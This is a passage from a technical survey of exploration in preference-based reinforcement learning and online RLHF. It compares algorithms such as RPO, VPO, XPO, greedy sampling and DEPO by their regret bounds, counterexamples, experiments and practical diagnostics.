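4. It asks for a label only if its beliefs disagree enough about the two trajectories.

The noise sometimes makes an unfamiliar policy look better than it is, so the learner tries it. Using noise also avoids the search over policy pairs that makes LPbRL impractical, because the learner only needs the best policy for one set of weights.

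When the previous policy is the opponent, the opponent does not depend on the current round's noise, as the proof requires. Each policy also appears once as the newcomer and once as the opponent, so its regret is counted only twice. Wu and Sun also recommend this choice in practice over drawing both trajectories from the same policy.

To decide whether to request a label, the learner draws two sets of reward weights from its current beliefs and calculates the difference in return between the trajectories under each. It requests a label when the two results differ on average by more than a threshold c. For normally distributed noise of scale σ, this average is about 1.13 σ √(xᵀΣ⁻¹x), where x is the feature difference between the trajectories and Σ is the design matrix of the labelled duels only. If x is always 1, σ is 2 and regularisation is negligible, the learner stops requesting labels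 after about 127 with c = 0.2 and about 510 with c = 0.1.

The rule depends on uncertainty about the return and does not account for how predictable the judge's answer is. If the learner believes that one trajectory's return is higher by between 8 and 10, it may still request a label, even though the judge will almost certainly prefer that trajectory. This is one way to see why κ still appears in the bounds.

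A larger threshold c requires fewer labels but leaves an error of about c in each round. If c = T^(−b), with b between 0 and ½, Wu and Sun prove that regret grows as T^(1−b) and the number of labels as T^(2b), ignoring other factors. So K labels give a regret of about T/√K. The table compares this with the two-phase learner for a million rounds, also ignoring constants.

| Labels (K) | Regret with separate phases | Regret with selective labels |
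|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 33,000 | 32,000 |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 103,000 | 3,200 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

With up to about T^(2/3) labels, a learner that explores first and exploits afterwards has at most twice the regret of the selective learner. A project that can collect only a few thousand labels over a million rounds therefore loses little by using this two-phase plan. Beyond about T^(2/3) labels, the two-phase learner's regret increases if it uses them all, because each label requires another exploratory duel.

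No algorithm can improve on the bounds in the last column by more than constant and logarithmic factors. The proof comes from work by Sekhari and colleagues on contextual dueling bandits, a special case of this problem. The idea is that K labels cannot reliably distinguish two policies whose returns differ by less than about 4/√K, so the learner may settle on the worse one and lose about 4T/√K over the run. On some problems, regret of order √T therefore requires a number of labels proportional to T.

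The table leaves out enormous factors. Wu and Sun's regret bound includes a term that does not grow with T but contains d^(17/2) H^(11/2), which exceeds 10²³ for 80 features and 20 steps. They acknowledge that the dependence on d and H may be loose. The result shows how regret trades off against the number of labels, but it can't be used to decide how many labels to collect.

For rewards and environments that are not linear, Wu and Sun propose a second algorithm, PbTS (Preference-based Thompson Sampling). It samples a reward function and an environment model from its current beliefs, runs the best policy for that sample alongside the previous policy, and uses the same kind of rule to decide when to request a label. Its regret, averaged over the prior, has the same trade-off with the number of labels, except that it also depends on a measure of how complex the possible rewards are. The difficult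 step is computing the learner's beliefs, which in practice requires approximations such as the random reweighting in PSPL.

### One switch between low regret and a good final policy

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues cover both aims with one algorithm, Randomized Preference Optimization (RPO). In each round it draws reward weights from a normal distribution,

w̃ ~ N(αŵ, ρ²V⁻¹),

finds a nearly best policy for the draw with any standard reinforcement learning method, and runs it against the policy from the round before. The user sets α to 1 to keep regret low, which centres the draws on the current estimate, or to 0 for pure exploration, which centres them on zero.

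The three policies from the LPbRL example, with estimated returns of 0.5, 0.4 and −0.4, show what the switch does. With the same estimates and design matrix and ρ = 0.5, RPO would pick them with these probabilities:

| | α = 1 | α = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | 65% | 6% |
| P2 | 35% | 47% |
| P3 | 0.02% | 47% |
| Estimated loss per run | 0.035 | 0.47 |
| Average squared uncertainty of a duel | 0.12 | 0.47 |

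At α = 0 the learner spends almost half of its runs on P3, even though all its evidence suggests that P3 is the worst. It chooses P3 so often because P2 and P3 lie far apart in the direction where its estimates are most uncertain. The average duel is about four times as informative, measured by squared uncertainty, but loses about thirteen times as much return. This trade is attractive in a simulator with an expensive judge, but not when a person wearing an exoskeleton has to experience the poor runs.

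With α = 1, RPO has the regret bound of √(κd³T) given earlier. With α = 0, regret may grow linearly, but RPO averages its weight estimates over all rounds, and the best policy for that average has an error of at most order √(κd³/T). Reaching an error of ε therefore takes about κd³/ε² labels. REGIME takes about κ²d²/ε², which is fewer if κ is less than d. With 80 features and κ = 5.1, REGIME needs about a sixteenth as many labels, but it has to search over pairs of policies, while RPO only solves ordinary reinforcement learning problems.

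Dividing the first bound by T gives the second. The theory therefore doesn't show that, with the same number of labels, pure exploration finds a better policy than a low-regret learner that picks at random from its past policies. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues leave open whether one algorithm could provide both of their guarantees without the switch.

### Picking the labels from a batch

RPO in this form uses a new label and solves a new reinforcement learning problem in every round. The second version, LRPO-OD (Lazy Randomized Preference Optimization with Optimal Design), collects duels in batches. Within a batch, the learner keeps its estimate fixed and runs policies for random draws against the best policy for that estimate. The batch ends when labelling every pair would multiply the determinant of the design matrix by more than 1 + C, for a user-chosen C. The learner then selects pairs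 for the judge to label, gets all the labels at once, and updates its estimate.

The learner chooses which pairs to label using *experimental design*, the branch of statistics that studies which measurements to take. It repeatedly adds the pair that most increases the determinant of the design matrix, and stops when the determinant reaches the value that labelling the whole batch would have given. For example, the design matrix might be diagonal with entries 100 and 4, and the batch might contain ten pairs, nine with feature difference (1, 0) and one with (0, 1). Labelling all ten would raise the determinant from 400 to 109 × 5 = 545. Labelling the (0, 1) pair twice raises it to 100 × 6 = 600, so two labels are enough.

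The calculation in the example treats the second label on the same pair as an independent answer. A person who sees the same two trajectories again will probably repeat the first answer, so the second label should come from somebody else with the same taste, or from a similar pair.

Batches grow longer as the learner gains knowledge. With two features, vectors no longer than 1, C = 1 and λ close to 1, there are at most 38 batches in a million rounds, by the theorem. The regret bound increases only by a constant factor. Given the lower bound above, the number of labels may not fall at all on the hardest problems, but Schlaginhaufen and colleagues expect the early stop to apply often.

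They tested the method on Cartpole, a simulated task in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright, and generated the preferences from the built-in reward. Each run had 30 rounds with five pairs of 150-step trajectories per round, so there were at most 150 labels, and they repeated every experiment ten times. With α = 1, RPO and both lazy versions (with and without experimental design) performed nearly as well as a learner trained on the true reward. LRPO-OD performed best and used the fewest labels. With α = 0, all three again ended with good policies, and LRPO-OD again used the fewest labels. However, the policies that all three ran during training were poor.

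The learner with access to the true reward looked it up 4,915,200 times, while RPO used 150 labels. This comparison covers only the judge's work, since RPO still trained a policy in the simulator in each of its 30 rounds. Cartpole is also an easy task, and the simulated judge had none of a person's inconsistencies. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues set the scale of the random noise with a simple formula in log t that omits κ and d. The runs show that the method can work with that amount of noise, but they don't test the scale that the theorems require.

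## Exploration when fine-tuning language models

When a developer fine-tunes a language model on preferences, the model writes two responses to a prompt and a judge picks the better one. A bad response does little harm if only the judge sees it, so labels are the scarce resource, as in a simulator. Theorists still bound a form of regret for this problem, and their results seem to conflict. Some theorists prove that popular exploration methods can fail for a very long time, while others prove that the model doesn't need to explore deliberately at all.

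### A response as a trajectory

The prompt is the start state, each token (a word or piece of a word) is an action, and the full response is the trajectory. The next state is the text so far plus the new token, so the learner doesn't have to learn the dynamics. Most of the theory treats a whole response as one action. The problem is then a *contextual bandit*, in which the learner sees some information, here the prompt, before it picks an action. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the learner has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-token responses to choose from.

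At first, developers mostly collected comparisons once and trained on that fixed set. In *online* fine-tuning, which spread in 2024, they keep collecting labels on the current model's responses. Early online methods relied on the model's own randomness for exploration. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* calls this passive exploration and argues that it can leave much of the response space untested even after many samples.

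### Regret with a KL penalty

Fine-tuning starts from a reference policy, usually a model already trained on good human-written answers. The developer wants a higher return without moving too far from that model, so the objective for a policy π is

J(π) = E[R(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average return of the responses y that π generates. The KL divergence in the second is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over those responses, so it is zero for the reference policy and grows as π departs from it. The weight β sets how heavily the objective penalizes a departure. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* that without such a penalty, training often leads to reward hacking (high scores for responses that people don't actually want) and a loss of diversity.

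The best policy under this objective has a simple form:

π*(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β).

*KL-regularised regret* is the sum over rounds of J(π*) − J(πₜ), where πₜ is the learner's policy in round t and π* is the best policy. Each term equals β KL(πₜ ‖ π*), so it measures how far the learner's policy is from the best one.

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A with a return of 1 and B with a return of 0.8, and the reference policy gives each half the time. With β = 0.1, the best policy under the KL-regularised objective gives A 88% of the time and B 12%. This policy has no KL-regularised regret, but its expected return is 0.024 lower per response than that of a policy that always gives A. Always giving A has a KL-regularised regret of 0.013 per response.

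KL-regularised regret would be a strange way to score a walking robot. It penalises differences from the initial policy, but an operator who wants the best gait has no reason to penalise a gait for being unlike the first one. It also usually counts only the policy being trained and leaves out whatever produced the other response in each comparison. For the robot, that would mean ignoring half of the runs, which the operator could not do.

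The penalty also changes the problem of the free duel. The learner gets no information when a deterministic favourite duels itself, but the best policy in this example is random. Two responses from it differ 21% of the time, so the learner can keep exploiting and still get some informative votes.

### Optimism in VPO, XPO and SELM

Three methods from 2024 added deliberate exploration: VPO (Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization), XPO (Exploratory Preference Optimization) and SELM (Self-Exploring Language Models). All three build on DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), which needs no separate reward model. DPO inverts the formula for the best policy, so that the model's own probabilities imply a difference in returns:

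R(y) − R(y′) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − β log(π(y′)/π_ref(y′)).

It then adjusts the model until these differences fit the votes, by logistic regression.

The three methods add a bonus of weight α to this fit. Among the rewards that explain the votes about equally well, the bonus favours those under which some policy could score highly. Votes never fix the overall level of the returns, so the methods measure this score against a *calibration policy*. Substituting the DPO formula turns the bonus into

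−β × the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses y from the calibration policy.

The learner gets a larger bonus for a model that is less likely to write what the calibration policy writes. But if those responses keep winning, the votes favor a model that is more likely to write them. The table shows which responses each method compares, as Li and Yan describe them, and includes passive online DPO as a baseline.

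| Method | First response | Second response | Bonus measured against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | Current model | Current model | No bonus |
| VPO | Current model | Current model | A fixed calibration policy |
| XPO and SELM | Current model | Reference policy | Reference policy |

These methods were a practical advance because earlier optimistic algorithms had to solve optimisation problems that are intractable for a language model. Their proven regret bounds grow as √T, but include a factor exponential in quantities such as the largest return divided by β. Li and Yan used two examples, each with three responses and no prompt, to show that this factor comes from the algorithms themselves and that better proofs could not remove it.

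### How VPO can miss the good response

The first example is the three-option case mentioned earlier, with one good response worth 1 and two poor ones worth 0. The reference policy gives all three equally often, and VPO starts from it. The calibration policy always gives the good response. Let β be 0.1 and let the learner know that returns lie between 0 and 1. Then VPO can go wrong as follows:

1. In the first round, both draws miss the good response with probability 4/9.
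2. The vote compares the two poor responses, or one of them with itself. It gives no information about the good one, so the votes fit equally well whatever return the learner assigns to it.
3. The bonus therefore decides. It is largest if the response that the calibration policy gives is worth 0 and at least one of the others is worth 1.
4. The best policy for these returns gives the good response at most once in about 22,000 draws.
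5. The next two draws almost certainly miss it too, and the learner is back at step 2.

The chance of missing the good response for e¹⁰/2 (about 11,000) rounds is at least 4/(9e), or about 0.16. Li and Yan prove that the loss in each of these rounds after the first is at least 0.5. A direct calculation with these numbers raises that bound to 0.93, so the regret is over 10,000 if the good response is missed for that long.

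Here an exploration bonus causes under-exploration. A smaller α doesn't help, because the votes place no limit on the good response's return, so any positive bonus is enough to cause the problem. Halving β to 0.05 extends the trap to about 240 million rounds.

The example depends on a calibration policy that gives the good response more than half the time, since the bonus pushes the model away from whatever that policy favours. It also gives each response a separate return, whereas a neural network generalises from one response to others like it. The learner could easily avoid the problem by first labelling ten pairs from the reference policy, since the chance that none contained the good response would be about 0.03%. But finding a good response that the reference policy rarely writes would take far more pairs.

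### A comparator that always loses

The obvious fix is to draw one response from the current policy and the other from the calibration policy, so that the duels cover the differences the bonus concerns. XPO and SELM do this, using the reference policy as the calibration policy. Li and Yan's second example shows what happens if the reference policy is bad.

Suppose the three responses have returns of 10, 8 and 0, and the reference policy produces the zero-return response 99.98% of the time and each of the others 0.01% of the time. Over 10,000 rounds, there is a 14% chance that the comparator is the zero-return response every time. If it is, there is about a 15% chance that it never wins a vote against either of the other two, so both happen in about 2% of runs.

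In those runs, the votes show only that the responses worth 10 and 8 are both far better than the worthless one. The fit gives both the maximum return, so the model writes each half the time. With β = 0.1, this lowers the return by 1 point per round and the KL penalty by 0.07, for a net loss of 0.93. The same problem arises when two good gaits are compared only with a fall.

The general result is weaker than this calculation. It guarantees a loss of at least 0.01 per round with probability at least 1/64. The number of rounds this lasts grows with the mismatch between the reference policy and the judge's preferences, up to a limit exponential in the largest return. One step of the proof slightly overstates how often the second-best response beats the worthless one, but the 2% here comes from the correct returns and is above 1/64. Most runs also escape earlier. With β this small, a single unusual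 vote can separate the two good responses, although it may favour the wrong one.

### Comparing successive policies

Li and Yan fix this by letting the comparator improve. In each round, the judge compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and the learner measures its bonus against the current policy instead of a fixed one. The previous policy improves as the model does, so the comparisons stay close enough to be informative. Wu and Sun's algorithm and RPO choose the policy to compare against in the same way.

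The regret of the repaired method grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)), multiplied by a polynomial in the number of responses and the largest return. The exponent is ½ at β = 0, 0.52 at β = 0.1, and ⅔ at β = 1. The bound also includes a mismatch factor raised to the power β. In the second example the mismatch factor is 10,000, so at β = 0.1 it multiplies the bound by about 2.5. By contrast, the lower bound for a fixed comparator grows in proportion to the mismatch factor itself.

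The theorem covers only bandits with a finite list of responses and no prompts. One term in the bound grows as A²√T, where A is the number of responses and T is the number of rounds. For A = 1,000, that term exceeds T until about 10¹² rounds, so the bound is uninformative at any realistic scale. Extending the analysis to prompts and finding the best possible exponent are open problems. Li and Yan conjecture that any method without the exponential factors must have a worse rate than √T.

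### Why greedy sampling can be enough

In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) removed the bonus. Their learner fits the returns to the votes by maximum likelihood and adopts the best policy for that fit. It then draws one response from this policy and one from the reference policy, gets a vote, and repeats. They prove that KL-regularised regret grows only as log T if all returns lie between 0 and 1.

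In an ordinary bandit, a greedy learner can drop the best option after one unlucky result. The penalty prevents that here, because every policy the learner can adopt gives each response at least e^(−1/β) times its probability under the reference policy. Every response that the reference policy can write therefore stays possible.

The penalty also reduces the loss from small errors. In the example with A and B, let β be 1, so the best policy gives A 55% of the time. If the learner estimates the difference in returns as 0.1 instead of 0.2, it loses 0.00124 per round, and if it estimates 0.15, it loses 0.00031. Halving the error cuts the loss to a quarter because the policy shifts gradually instead of switching from one response to the other. If the error after t rounds is about 1/√t, the loss is about 1/t, and the total over T rounds grows as log T. Without a penalty, the loss can be as large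 as the error, and the total grows as √T.

Regret also grows logarithmically only because it excludes the comparator response, which comes from the reference policy. In the same example with β = 0.1, the reference policy's loss is 0.043 per round. If both responses counted, as both gaits do for a robot, the comparator would add 0.022 to the average loss every round and regret would grow linearly.

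### How the bounds depend on beta

The greedy bound includes a factor of e^(1/β), which the authors acknowledge is a drawback of dropping optimism. In a later paper from the same group, *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) compare responses from successive policies and keep a bonus by adding the uncertainty about each response to its estimated return. Their regret also grows as log T for returns between 0 and 1, but with a factor of 1/β instead of e^(1/β).

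| β | Factor with greedy sampling, e^(1/β) | Factor with optimism, 1/β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 10 |
| 0.03 | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 33 |
| 0.01 | 3 × 10⁴³ | 100 |

The values of β used in practice are near the bottom of the table. Li and Yan cite 0.01 to 0.02 as the best range for InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model of 2022. At those values, the bound in the greedy theorem is too large to be informative. Wu, Yang and colleagues tested greedy sampling only at β = 1, in simulations with six responses, and compared it with two levels of optimism for each type of preference model. Its regret was slightly higher than that of the optimistic methods and grew at a similar rate. This agrees with the theorem, but the exponential factor is only 2.7 at β = 1, so the simulations don't test the smaller values that matter most in practice.

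Even without the exponential, a small β weakens the logarithmic result. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) studies learners that see numerical rewards instead of votes and proves nearly matching upper and lower bounds. For n options, regret is of order (n/β) log T, up to a further logarithmic factor, when the penalty is strong, and of order √(nT), as in an ordinary bandit, when it is weak. With ten options and a million rounds, ignoring constants, (n/β) log T is about 1,400 at β = 0.1 and 14,000 at β = 0.01, while √(nT) is about 3,200. So at β = 0.01 the learner is still in the √T regime after a million rounds.

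Lee and colleagues show that greedy sampling can also avoid the exponential if the available responses cover every direction of the feature space well enough. Their bound is the smaller of two expressions, of order (d⁴/β)(log T)² and d²√T, which both grow as coverage gets worse. With ten features and β = 0.1, the logarithmic expression becomes smaller only after about 500 billion rounds, even with a coverage value of 1. The main theoretical interest is that the result holds for any strongly convex penalty, not only KL, and for judges whose preferences run in cycles, where the goal is a policy that no other policy beats.

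Wu, Shi and colleagues also study other *f-divergences*, theY family that includes KL. For some of these, such as a mixture of KL and a chi-squared term, the constant in their bound is smaller than for KL, and in simulations with ten responses the learners came closer to the best policy. But each divergence defines a different objective and a different best policy, so a smaller gap to the best policy doesn't show that the responses are better. Their second algorithm needs no bonus and mostly samples responses whose probability would change most if the estimated return changed. The error of its final policy shrinks as 1/T once T is large. With a KL penalty, this sampling policy is the current policy, which helps to explain why greedy sampling does well.

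### Do the results conflict?

The counterexamples are compatible with the greedy theorem because a logarithmic bound describes how regret grows only in the long run. A regret curve can rise linearly for 11,000 rounds, then flatten, and still satisfy a logarithmic bound with a factor of 22,000. With a small β, training may end before the curve flattens.

They also concern different algorithms. VPO draws both responses from the current policy, while the greedy learner draws one from the reference policy. In the first counterexample, the reference policy produces the good response a third of the time, so the greedy learner would test it almost immediately, and its regret should be tiny compared with its regret bound.

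The second counterexample is a more serious problem for greedy sampling, which uses the same fixed comparator. If the worthless response loses every vote, maximum likelihood gives both good responses the highest return, with or without a bonus. The greedy theorem doesn't cover this example, because it assumes that all returns lie between 0 and 1, and the example needs two responses whose returns differ by 2. A developer whose reference policy often writes hopeless answers should therefore not take the theorem as a reason to keep using that policy as the comparator.

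The conjecture about slower rates is harder to reconcile with the optimistic f-divergence bound, which grows as log T and has no exponential factor in 1/β. Both can be right only if the conjecture is about the range of returns, which the f-divergence bound fixes at 1.

### When returns differ widely

A range of 1 is a strong assumption for a language model. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the best response would then beat the worst only 73% of the time, whereas a correct answer to a mathematics question should almost always beat a wrong one. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* addresses the exponential factor, measured by κ, that comes from large differences in return. Unlike e^(1/β), this factor would remain even with a large β.

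The paper's algorithm, SE-POPO, works in intervals. During each interval, the second response comes from the same *sampler*, a frozen copy of an earlier policy. An inner routine called POPO trains the current policy by DPO plus a bonus, as XPO does. However, POPO's bonus is the predicted chance of beating the sampler instead of the predicted return. The trained policy then becomes the sampler for the next interval.

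POPO achieves low preference regret, measured here as the best policy's win rate against the sampler minus the current policy's. Preference regret understates large losses, so the paper also proves a bound that converts it back into return. If a response's return is at most 1 higher than that of the sampler's response, its shortfall in return from the best response is at most 20 R_max times its shortfall in win rate, where R_max is the range of returns. The bound doesn't cover responses with larger gains over the sampler, but a policy that produces them makes a much better sampler for the next interval.

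This makes the number of labels polynomial in the range of returns, where earlier bounds were exponential. The guarantee covers the final policy's return without the KL penalty, so it doesn't overlap with Li and Yan's later claim to the first regret bound polynomial in every parameter. Both methods rely on an opponent that improves along with the model.

### A bonus based on past comparisons

The bonuses described so far depend on what the current policy is likely to write and don't directly account for which comparisons the judge has already made. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a few votes against a type of response can cause a learner using such bonuses to rarely sample it again. Their method, DEPO (Data-dependent Exploration for Preference Optimization), again uses the design matrix.

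DEPO takes its features from the language model itself. It runs each response through a frozen copy of the model, averages the last layer's activations over the tokens, and compresses the result to 512 numbers. The feature difference x between two responses goes into the design matrix V, and the uncertainty is √(xᵀV⁻¹x), as in the robot tasks. DEPO adds a multiple of this uncertainty to the predicted difference in returns inside POPO's bonus, so that pairs unlike any the judge has seen look more promising.

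The theory adds less than it appears to. For preference regret, the paper proves a worst-case bound of order e^(O(S)) d√T, where S limits the size of the reward weights, so the bound again depends exponentially on the range of returns. A second bound, meant to be better when the comparisons are diverse, replaces d√T with √(dT/γ), where γ measures how well the comparisons cover every direction in feature space. But the feature differences have length at most 1, so γ can't exceed 1/d and √(dT/γ) is never smaller than d√T.

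Unlike the version in the theorem, the practical version also rescales the uncertainty so that a typical pair always gets a bonus of 0.02. The bonus therefore doesn't fade as labels accumulate, and it changes a typical pair's weight in the exploration part of the training gradient by at most about 2%.

### Experiments with language models

Zhang and colleagues compared DEPO with DPO, XPO and POPO on Llama-3-8B, an open eight-billion-parameter model from 2024. Each method ran for three iterations of generating responses, collecting labels and training. The labels came from a reward model also based on Llama-3-8B. The table gives the results after the third iteration. The same reward model produced the average scores and the win rates, which are apparently against the starting model. The last column gives results on AlpacaEval 2.0, a public benchmark that uses a different model as judge.

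| Method | Win rate, prompts like those in training | Win rate, general prompts | Average score, prompts like those in training | Average score, general prompts | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | −5.54 | −7.92 | 10.2 |
| DPO | 72.5% | 91.2% | −2.36 | −0.02 | 36.1 |
| XPO | 72.9% | 91.6% | −2.11 | 0.64 | 38.2 |
| POPO | 73.2% | 92.4% | −2.02 | 0.60 | 40.1 |
| DEPO | 74.1% | 92.8% | −1.94 | 0.66 | 41.6 |

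The ranking of the methods matches the paper's claims, but most of the gain comes from simply collecting fresh labels. DPO, which has no bonus, achieves about nine-tenths of DEPO's improvement in average score on both sets of prompts, and DEPO's lead in win rate is 1.6 points on both. The difference is larger, 5.4 points, on the benchmark with the independent judge. This is the best evidence here for exploration bonuses, because a model can't raise that score merely by exploiting the quirks of the judge used in its training. On tests of knowledge and mathematics, the methods ended within about 1.5 points of each other.

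Another experiment in the same paper makes the small differences harder to trust. Cutting DEPO's exploration weight to a tenth of its default lowered the average score on prompts like those in training from −1.94 to −3.89, and doubling the default weight lowered it to −3.54. With the smaller weight, DEPO should behave much like plain DPO, which has no exploration bonus and scored −2.36. Too little exploration therefore can't explain a score as low as −3.89, so the results probably vary between runs by more than the reported margins suggest.

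The paper also reports that DEPO's comparisons covered more directions of the feature space than DPO's, but its figures are inconsistent. By one measure, ten directions account for 69% of the variation in DPO's comparisons. That would limit the effective number of directions to about 21 out of 512, or 4%, but the paper reports 73%.

The choice of opponent seems to matter more than the bonus. The main comparison doesn't show this, because every method there, including XPO, drew both responses from the current model. In a separate test of DEPO, the experimenters drew one response from the previous iteration's model and one from the reference policy. With this change, the win rate after three iterations fell only from 92.5% to 91.7%, but the average score fell from 0.21 to −2.63. The second counterexample would lead one to expect this, but it is a single comparison, and both sources of responses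 changed at once.

In a final test, the judge was a set of programs. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote two solutions to a programming problem, and the one that passed more test cases won. After three iterations, the share of held-out problems solved at the first attempt was:

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 56.1% | 3.8% | 6.9% |
| DPO | 57.6% | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| XPO | 58.4% | 15.2% | 9.4% |
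| POPO | 58.2% | 15.0% | 9.2% |
| DEPO | 62.5% | 18.8% | 9.7% |

DEPO's lead over DPO is clearer here, at four to five points on the easy and medium problems, though the paper gives no margins of error for this test. Responses are scored on whether they are correct, so they can't gain points by sounding appealing. The result therefore applies to tasks with checkable answers and provides little evidence about learning what people like.

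None of these experiments used human judges. The main comparison used a reward model instead, which DEPO took from the POPO experiments. The greedy and f-divergence papers generated their votes from a formula. A reward model applies the same standard to every pair, while human raters disagree with one another and may tire or change their minds. An exploration bonus steers the language model towards unfamiliar responses, which may be the ones on which raters disagree most and a reward model is least reliable.

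## Recognising over-exploration and under-exploration in practice

Calculating regret requires the return of the best policy and of every policy the learner ran. In a simulator, an engineer can easily calculate regret by writing a reward and hiding it from the learner. When the learner is deployed with a human judge, nobody knows these returns, so the engineer has to use substitutes for regret. Each substitute can miss one of the two failures, over-exploration or under-exploration.

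### The slope of simulated regret

If regret grows as a power of the number of duels, then a plot of log regret against log duels is a straight line whose slope is that power. Two points on the curve are enough to estimate it:

slope = log(R₂ / R₁) / log(T₂ / T₁).

Suppose regret is 100 after 1,000 duels. If it reaches 200 after 4,000 duels, the log-log slope is log 2 / log 4 = 0.5, as with √T regret. If it reaches 400, the slope is 1, so regret is growing linearly and the learner is losing as much per duel as before.

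A slope near 1 can mean that a learner explores too much or too little. With the policies A, B and C from earlier, whose returns are 1, 0.8 and 0, the slope is 1 both for a learner that always picks its duels at random, which should explore less, and for one that settles on B, which should explore more. A learner that explores the right amount also has a slope near 1 at the start, before it has enough votes to discard any policy.

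A low slope can be misleading too, because cumulative regret includes everything the learner lost early on. Suppose a learner loses 400 in its first 1,000 duels and then settles on a policy that is 0.02 worse than the best. Its regret after 4,000 duels is 460, so the slope between 1,000 and 4,000 duels is 0.1, which looks good. The slope between one million and four million duels is 0.99. The average loss over recent duels shows the problem much sooner, because it stays at 0.02, whereas under √T regret it would halve each time the number of duels quadrupled.

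The engineer should also plot each run separately. If a learner compares A with B 100 times and then keeps the winner, its regret averaged over runs has a slope of about 0.9 between 1,000 and 4,000 duels, but about five runs in six have a slope of 0 and the rest have a slope just above 1.

### Telling the two failures apart

Four further measurements help to separate the failures.

| Measurement | Over-exploration | Under-exploration |
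|---|---|---|
| Returns of the policies in recent duels | Well below the return of the learner's current favourite | Close to the return of the current favourite |
| Spread of the policies the learner samples | Wide | Narrow |
| Uncertainty between the leading candidates | Small compared with the estimated gap | Large compared with the estimated gap |
| Final policies after several restarts | Equally good | Different in quality |

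None of these signs is conclusive alone. A learner that has correctly finished exploring also samples a narrow range of policies, with returns close to that of the policy it ranks highest, so a narrow range is a warning only if the leading candidates are still hard to tell apart. Poor policies in recent duels may be deliberate, as in the Cartpole runs where Schlaginhaufen and colleagues switched their learner to pure exploration and still got good final policies.

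The learner can measure uncertainty using quantities it already has. In the earlier example with P1, P2 and P3, it could rule out P3 but not P2. Running P1 against itself at that point would be under-exploring, because P2 could still be better. Continuing to run P3 would be over-exploring, unless only the number of labels mattered. But this check depends on the confidence radius, and a radius that is too small makes policies look ruled out when they could still be better.

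The engineer can restart the whole procedure with the same judge and different random choices, then compare the final policies. This check doesn't depend on the learner's own estimate of its uncertainty. Agreement between the policies is weak evidence of success. The learner that compares A with B 100 times settles on B in 16% of runs, but five restarts would still all agree 42% of the time. The restarts also use the same features, so they can all miss the same behaviour. Disagreement is more informative, but two different policies may be equally good, and the engineer has to run duels between them to find out.

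### Tests with a real judge

When the judge is human, the closest substitute for a regret curve is the win rate against a *held-out set*, a fixed collection of policies that the learner never trains on. The engineer should measure this win rate separately for the policies the learner is currently running and for the policy it would return if it stopped now.

Suppose the held-out set contains only B. The learner that picks duels among A, B and C at random runs policies that win 45% of their duels against B on average, but it would return A, which wins 55%. This gap is a sign of over-exploration. For the learner that has settled on B, both figures are 50%, so the test does not detect its under-exploration. If the set contained A instead, both figures would be 45%, and the engineer would know that a better policy exists. The set should therefore include policies from other sources, such as a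 separate restart or a hand-designed controller.

These tests require many labels. A win rate near 50% measured with 400 labels has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of 3.5 points. The engineer would need 800 labels, 400 for each rate, for a gap between 45% and 55% to be nearly three standard errors. If the judge is also wearing the robot, the held-out duels add to the regret.

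A held-out set of opponents also stops being useful once the learner wins almost every duel against them, because further improvement barely changes the win rate. Adding stronger opponents fixes this, but the engineer needs to keep some old ones so that results from different dates remain comparable.

A change in the judge's preferences can also lower the win rate. If an operator begins to care more about noise than speed, a policy that has not changed will start to lose. Repeating the same duel between two held-out policies at every check would help detect this, since neither policy changes.

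### Deep networks and the choice of what to label

In larger simulated tasks, neural networks replace the hand-made features, and learners usually measure uncertainty by how much several reward networks disagree. The judge compares short segments, often 50 steps long, instead of whole trajectories. Most of these experiments measure the policy's performance after a given number of labels rather than regret, so over-exploration here mainly means wasted labels.

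Many of these methods start from PEBBLE, a 2021 method that stores all past behaviour and requests preferences for the segments on which its reward networks disagree most. *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Shu and colleagues, 2022) adds an exploration bonus to PEBBLE. The resulting method, RUNE, trains three reward networks from different random starting points. The agent's reward is the average of their predictions plus a multiple of their standard deviation, so the agent visits states whose reward is uncertain. The multiple starts at 0.05 and decays exponentially, halving about every 700 training steps at the fastest of the three decay rates tested and about every 69,000 at the slowest.

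RUNE was tested on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, with a scripted judge that always preferred the segment with the higher true reward. The table gives some of the final success rates, as averages and standard deviations over five runs.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 0.80 ± 0.40 | 1.00 ± 0 |
| Sweep Into | 5,000 | 0.80 ± 0.08 | 0.90 ± 0.14 |
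| Door Unlock | 5,000 | 0.66 ± 0.42 | 0.80 ± 0.40 |
| Door Close | 500 | 0.80 ± 0.40 | 1.00 ± 0 |

Four perfect runs and one complete failure would give a result of 0.80 ± 0.40. This is the restart symptom, and it still occurs on Door Unlock with RUNE. On Sweep Into with 10,000 labels, RUNE may have prevented one failure in five runs, but if both methods failed equally often, a single failure would still occur with PEBBLE rather than RUNE half the time. The overall pattern is more convincing. Across 14 combinations of task and label budget, two of which used a different base method, RUNE raised the average success rate in 12 and tied in two. The comparison favours RUNE somewhat, because Liang and colleagues report the best of several settings for its bonus, and plain PEBBLE has no bonus to tune.

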